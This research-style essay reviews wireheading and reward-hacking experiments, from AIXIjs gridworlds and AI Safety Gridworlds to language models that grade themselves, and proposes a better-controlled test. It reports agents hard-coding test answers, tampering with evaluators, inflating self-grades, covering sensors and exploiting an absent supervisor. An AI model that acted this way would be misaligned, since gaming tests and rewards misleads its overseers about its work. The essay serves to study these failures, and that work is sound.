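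An agent's failure to wirehead is also hard to interpret. If an agent avoided the tile in all 50 runs, its true rate of wireheading could still be as high as 6 percent. Leike and colleagues point out that tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove there isn't one.

To learn how often AI systems cheat outside toy worlds, researchers have to test those systems. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 language models multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. The models took these shortcuts at rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reports that modern AI agents often cheat, for example by hard-coding the answers to automated tests or hacking the tests. These findings cover more than wireheading, and the rates depend on which tasks the testers chose.

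The AIXIjs demonstrations also cannot show that an agent would discover a device its designers had not described to it. Evidence from other systems is mixed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained language models on coding problems with exploitable flaws, and the models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless they were told to look for exploits. A model that can carry out a hack may therefore still fail to find it unaided.

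### Is the result built in?

An obvious objection is that the blue tile could not have taught anyone anything, because a reward maximizer takes the larger reward and the programmer offered it one. Aslanides calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent that wants to maximize reward, and says the demo was designed to illustrate this. Lamont and colleagues likewise say each AIXIjs demo was designed to showcase a theoretical result. If the agent had ignored the tile, a reasonable programmer would have looked for a bug or increased the planning horizon rather than rejected the theory.

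The theory describes a perfect planner, but the software plans using only a few hundred simulated futures. The formula determines which outcome the agent prefers, but not whether the agent finds a way to reach it. In some of Majha and colleagues' runs, the agents did not find a way.

The demonstration provides almost no evidence about what a reward maximizer prefers, because its designers fixed that preference in advance. It provides some evidence that a very limited planner can act on the preference, but this evidence is weaker than it could have been because the tile's enormous reward made the planning easier.

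The objection applies to many other tests of this kind. Leike and colleagues judge their agents by a performance score that the agents never see, and write that ordinary learning algorithms were bound to do badly on it. In one environment, an agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and it can put a bucket over its head that makes all of them look watered. They ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't a clever way to water the plants. They answer that designers will make mistakes in specifying rewards, so we want agents that follow the spirit of an objective. This is a good reason to build the test, but it is unsurprising that an agent fails when it has no way to infer that spirit.

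### Gwern's case for planning agents

In *AI Risk Demos*, Gwern argues that planning agents make better demonstrations than agents that learn by trial and error. The argument starts from a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. An agent earns reward for each block it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode once it detects a block going in. The agent can earn more by obstructing the camera's view with one block and then pushing in several others.

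Gwern programmed a browser version with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from past rewards without planning. It took perhaps 100,000 trials to learn the trick. A planner that searches through simulated futures could find the same trick before ever trying it, so its past behavior would give no warning. The DQN's slow learning therefore doesn't show that people would always have time to notice bad behavior and switch an agent off.

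The AIXIjs run supports this argument because the agent headed for a tile it had never visited. But Gwern suggests that the planner could use the gridworld program itself as its model of the world, which would give it the same knowledge Aslanides gave the AIXIjs agent. Such a planner can surprise an observer, but it finds only possibilities that its programmer put into the model.

Gwern also suggests varying the quality of the agent's model and the amount of search to show where the behavior changes, which would make the demonstration more informative. For example, an agent might usually find a good strategy with 1,000 simulations and a bad one with 10,000. Those numbers are only illustrative, but more search has a similar effect in the corridor example from the AIXIjs grid. If the blue tile is exactly six steps away and the horizon is six, 1,000 random playouts have about a 6 percent chance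 of finding it, and 10,000 have about a 47 percent chance. Aslanides varied the number of simulations only for the ordinary task of finding the dispenser.

Gwern also suggests drawing the search tree as it grows, with good strategies in green and bad ones in red. Aslanides says the planner is often "like a black box" and asks whether its search can be visualized well. Even a plain record of the planner's estimates would show whether the tile's predicted reward drew the agent towards it or the agent merely wandered in that direction.

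### The agent's program is not in the grid

Another objection is that the demonstration is irrelevant to a self-modifying agent, which could rewrite its goals, beliefs or planner. The blue tile changes what the agent receives, but the agent's own program is outside the grid, where no action can reach it.

Participants in an online debate about AIXI*tl*, Hutter's reduced version of AIXI, considered what would happen if the agent ran on a computer inside its own world. If its output only moves a robot's arms, it cannot directly edit its program. If its output overwrites its program, whatever runs after the first step may no longer be AIXI*tl*, and the theorems about AIXI*tl* no longer apply. One critic of AIXI concluded that better approximations of it would not be enough to build a general AI.

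Defenders replied that any agent that starts out without knowing how its world works would probably wreck itself by editing its program at random, so the example does not show a problem specific to AIXI. They also suggested that a programmer could keep a backup, so that the machine would run whatever program AIXI*tl* produced and then restore AIXI*tl* for the next step. The critic accepted that something like this might work but thought a toy model designed for studying self-modification would be a more direct approach.

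The two sides agreed most about wireheading. The critic accepted that AIXI would interfere with the physical signals on its input channel to get higher rewards. They disagreed about the rest of the machine. The critic argued that AIXI would not pay even a penny to stop a cosmic ray from damaging the memory that holds its program, because it assumes it will always keep choosing its own actions. A defender answered that AIXI could learn a very accurate model of a machine that behaves as it does and predict what would happen after that machine was destroyed, much as people can think about the world after their death.

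The embeddedness objection is strong against any claim about self-modification but much weaker against a claim about wireheading through the inputs, which the tile represents. The objection also matters for self-protection, because the world could alter the program of Ring and Orseau's surviving agent but cannot alter the program of any AIXIjs agent.

Demonstrations also have no agreed theory of embedded AIXI to implement. AIXI does not belong to its own model class, because that class contains only environments easier to compute than AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI therefore cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI.

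In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter examine the most direct fix, which they call joint AIXI. It predicts its actions and percepts as one sequence, instead of treating its actions as choices made from outside. People had generally assumed this would fail, but nobody seemed to have analyzed it in detail.

Wyeth and Hutter use a world that copies the agent's last action as its reward, so action 1 brings a reward of 1 and action 0 a reward of 0. Ordinary AIXI can learn this rule because its model class includes the world that follows it. But they show that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the copying will continue. Joint AIXI also treats its actions as evidence, so actions that follow no computable pattern can keep shifting weight among its hypotheses.

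This is a worst-case result. No program can generate such a sequence, and joint AIXI might never choose one itself. The agent's probabilities can also sum to less than 1, since some of its hypotheses allow the sequence to stop. If one rescales them to sum to 1, the agent eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether anything similar holds for environments with randomness is an open question.

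Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which has access to an idealized oracle that lets its model class include agents like itself. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own program. A model by Orseau and Ring is at the other extreme, with an agent that is only a collection of bits inside the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

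A gridworld can still include a small, genuine self-modification. In another environment from Leike and colleagues, the agent earns 50 for reaching the gold and loses 1 per step. A flask of whisky on the way gives a bonus of 5, but drinking it makes 90 percent of the agent's later actions random. On open ground, the agent would then approach the gold at about a tenth of its normal speed. Rainbow drank the whisky because it learns what the best policy would earn if the agent could follow it. A version that used SARSA's learning rule, which takes the agent's actual behavior into account, learned to avoid the flask.

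AIXIjs could include a tile similar to its existing blue one that gave a small reward bonus and cut the planner's budget from 600 simulations to six. The agent would probably step on it, because its model predicts percepts but does not represent its planner, so it would expect to plan just as well afterward. This would be a failure of embeddedness, which the blue tile cannot produce.

### Language models that grade themselves

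The experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting, has a control that is missing from AIXIjs. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then, in two of the three conditions, to grade their own answer between 0 and 1:

- **Control.** The model gives no grade, and its reward is its true score on the task.
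- **Honest.** The model grades itself, but its reward is still the true score.
- **Selfgrade.** The model grades itself, and the grade is its reward.

The last two conditions used identical prompts, so any difference in their results must come from whether the grade controlled the reward, not from the act of grading.

A short proof shows why the ideal policy in the Selfgrade condition is to give a grade of 1. Suppose honest work earns at most $r<1$ per step, and awarding oneself a 1 is always possible. Whatever the model does now, it can get the maximum reward at every later step. The value $Q$ of grading itself 1 now therefore exceeds the value of honest work now by

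$$Q(\text{grade }1)-Q(\text{honest work})\ \ge\ 1-r\ >\ 0$$

The agent can always use the device here, and doing so carries no penalty, so the setup determines this result even more than it did the blue tile result. The experiment tested whether a real training process would find the policy, which the proof doesn't show.

The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds. On summarization, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, but training on its own grades made it worse at the task. Its true score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition.

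On summarization, self-assigned grades exceeded true scores by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and by about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where inflating the grade did not increase the reward. Control over the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92, or 40 percent. Without the Honest condition for comparison, all of the inflation would have looked like wireheading.

Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the scoring method. Africa and Ting used ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can get a low score, so a model that gives it a high grade is not necessarily overconfident. In the other two tasks, where the right answer is clear, the inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

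Wireheading also did not always stop the models from doing the task. In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right. This fits the theory, since a model that can grade itself 1 whatever it answers gets no more reward for a wrong answer than for a right one.

The equivalent control in AIXIjs would be a blue tile that did nothing, in the same place in the same grid. This control matters because an agent can enter the tile by accident while looking for the dispenser. Aslanides found that the Square and Shannon knowledge-seeking agents visited, on average, about two thirds of the reachable tiles in 200 steps on the standard grid. If a reward-seeking agent explored as much, a count of the runs that ended in wireheading would include many accidents. Majha and colleagues compared only two runs, which is too few to measure how often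 such accidents happen.

### Gridworlds as text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the nine environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text. The prompts showed four large language models the grid and the available actions but did not describe the goal, the rewards or what counted as safe, partly to keep the models from recognizing a familiar test. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, spread over five random seeds. The researchers recorded both the observed reward and a hidden reward that measured what the designers wanted.

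The tomato environment comes closest to wireheading, because the bucket changes what the agent observes. GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.3 and an average hidden reward of 3.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both, so it apparently gained nothing from the bucket. The highest possible observed reward was about 55, so none of the models came close to spending the whole episode under the bucket. The averages don't show whether GPT-5-mini used the bucket on purpose.

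A gap between observed and hidden rewards is even harder to interpret in another environment, Absent Supervisor. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A supervisor is present in half the episodes. Taking a shortcut across a penalty tile lowers the observed reward by 30 only if the supervisor is present, but it lowers the hidden reward by 30 every time. All four models' observed rewards exceeded their hidden rewards, by 13.5 to 17.1 points, and Çağatan and Zhao treat this as specification gaming.

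But an agent that never noticed the supervisor and always took the shortcut would also have a gap of 15, because the observed reward would include the penalty in half the episodes and the other measure would include it in all of them. An agent that took the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent would have the same gap but a higher observed reward. The agent that always took the shortcut could not average an observed reward above 35, even if it lost no reward for each step, and the best of the four models averaged 28. Çağatan and Zhao also report that the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. It seems more likely that the models did not know the rule than that they exploited the supervisor's absence.

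The training experiments provide better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Before training, these models did very badly and had no comparable gap between observed and hidden reward. In Absent Supervisor, the largest reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, although its training stopped before it fully converged. Since 40 is more than 35, it must often have avoided the penalty when the supervisor was present. The gap of 15 suggests that it still took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

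In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it can earn reward by stepping back and forth on one arrow. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, out of a possible 50 or so. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the models never tried completing laps. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix the similar problem in Absent Supervisor.

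Exploration is probably only part of the explanation. According to Leike and colleagues, going back and forth earns as much reward as completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any extra training, had an observed reward of only 24. So even if the smaller models had discovered laps, they would have gained little reward by switching. To that extent, the failure was built into the setup, as it was with the blue tile.

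Two of the study's checks are worth copying. In the first, the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, and its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, so part of its earlier failure came from not knowing the task. In the second, they read the models' reasoning. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored very well in the environment with the interruption because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, not because it accepted being stopped. After the shutdown, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

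| Control | In the language-model studies | Equivalent in AIXIjs |
|---|---|---|
| Device with no effect on reward | Africa and Ting's Honest condition | A blue tile that does nothing |
| Separate measure of the task | True score or hidden reward | Reward without the tile's changes |
| Information given or withheld | Boat Race with and without a stated goal | The tile's effect known or uncertain |
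| Evidence about the agent's reasons | The models' written reasoning | The planner's estimates for each action |

### A better experiment

A more informative test would need only modest additions to AIXIjs. The agent should not know in advance what the device does. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) similarly describes the whisky flask to language-model agents only as an "item" worth 5 points, without mentioning that it randomizes later actions.

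Suppose the agent starts on a dispenser it has already found, which gives an average reward of 74.75 per step. The blue tile is four steps away. The agent assigns equal probability to two hypotheses: that the tile fixes all later rewards at 100, the most the dispenser can give, and that it fixes them at −1. A sample tile on the other side of the dispenser has the same effect as the blue tile, but only for one step, and it works only once.

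Over a horizon of 20 steps, without discounting, the agent's main options have these average totals:

| Plan | If the tile pays 100 | If the tile pays −1 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay on the dispenser | 1,495 | 1,495 | 1,495 |
| Go straight to the blue tile | 1,697 | −20 | 838.5 |
| Try the sample tile, then decide | 1,671.75 | 1,419.25 | 1,545.5 |

An ideal planner with this horizon would try the sample and go to the blue tile only if the sample gave a reward of 100. With a horizon of 16 steps or fewer, it would gain nothing by testing and could stay where it was. The theory therefore predicts that the same agent will behave differently depending on its horizon and what it learns, so the result would be less built into the setup. If the agent knew the sample tile was broken, it should stay on the dispenser at any of these horizons.

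The Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeking agent would be a useful comparison. It should also try the sample tile, since that would settle which hypothesis is true, but it would then have no particular reason to go to the blue tile.

This version tests whether an agent can tell which of two described effects is real. To test whether it can discover an effect that nobody described, researchers would need a general learner such as MC-AIXI-CTW and a device that works by the ordinary rules of the world. They could borrow REALab's method and make the reward equal to the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. On a ten-by-ten grid, two blocks in the same row can be at most nine tiles apart, so the size of the grid would limit the reward.

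A separate set of runs should include a threat to the device. The agent could start on a working blue tile that has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently at each step, with no dispenser in reach. Stepping on a lock two steps away would remove the risk. If a failed device gives no reward, the agent's expected total reward over 20 steps is about 1,219 if it ignores the lock and about 1,810 if it goes straight to it. The control would be a lock that does nothing. Several locks that each removed part of the risk would also give the agent something like resources to gather.

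For each version, the researchers should report how often the agent tested the sample, reached the blue tile or used the lock, at horizons of 6, 12 and 20 steps and with 600, 2,000 and 10,000 simulations per action. Fifty runs per setting would measure a rate near one half to within about 14 percentage points. The main experiment would take 900 runs, with 50 for each of the nine combinations of horizon and simulation count under each of the blue tile's two possible effects. At the speed Aslanides reported for a desktop computer in 2016, 900 runs of 200 steps would take about 37 hours if running time grows in proportion to the horizon and the number of simulations.

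Larger simulation budgets matter because testing the sample gains only about 50 points over 20 steps, while the dispenser's total varies by almost 200 from one simulation to the next. If the agent stayed on the dispenser with 600 simulations but tested the sample with 10,000, limited planning would explain the difference. If it never tested the sample at any budget, the researchers could give it the same choice with a dispenser that always gave exactly 74.75. If the agent still stayed on the dispenser, that would suggest a fault in the planner, such as the one that might explain why AIξ earned less reward than the entropy-seeking agents.
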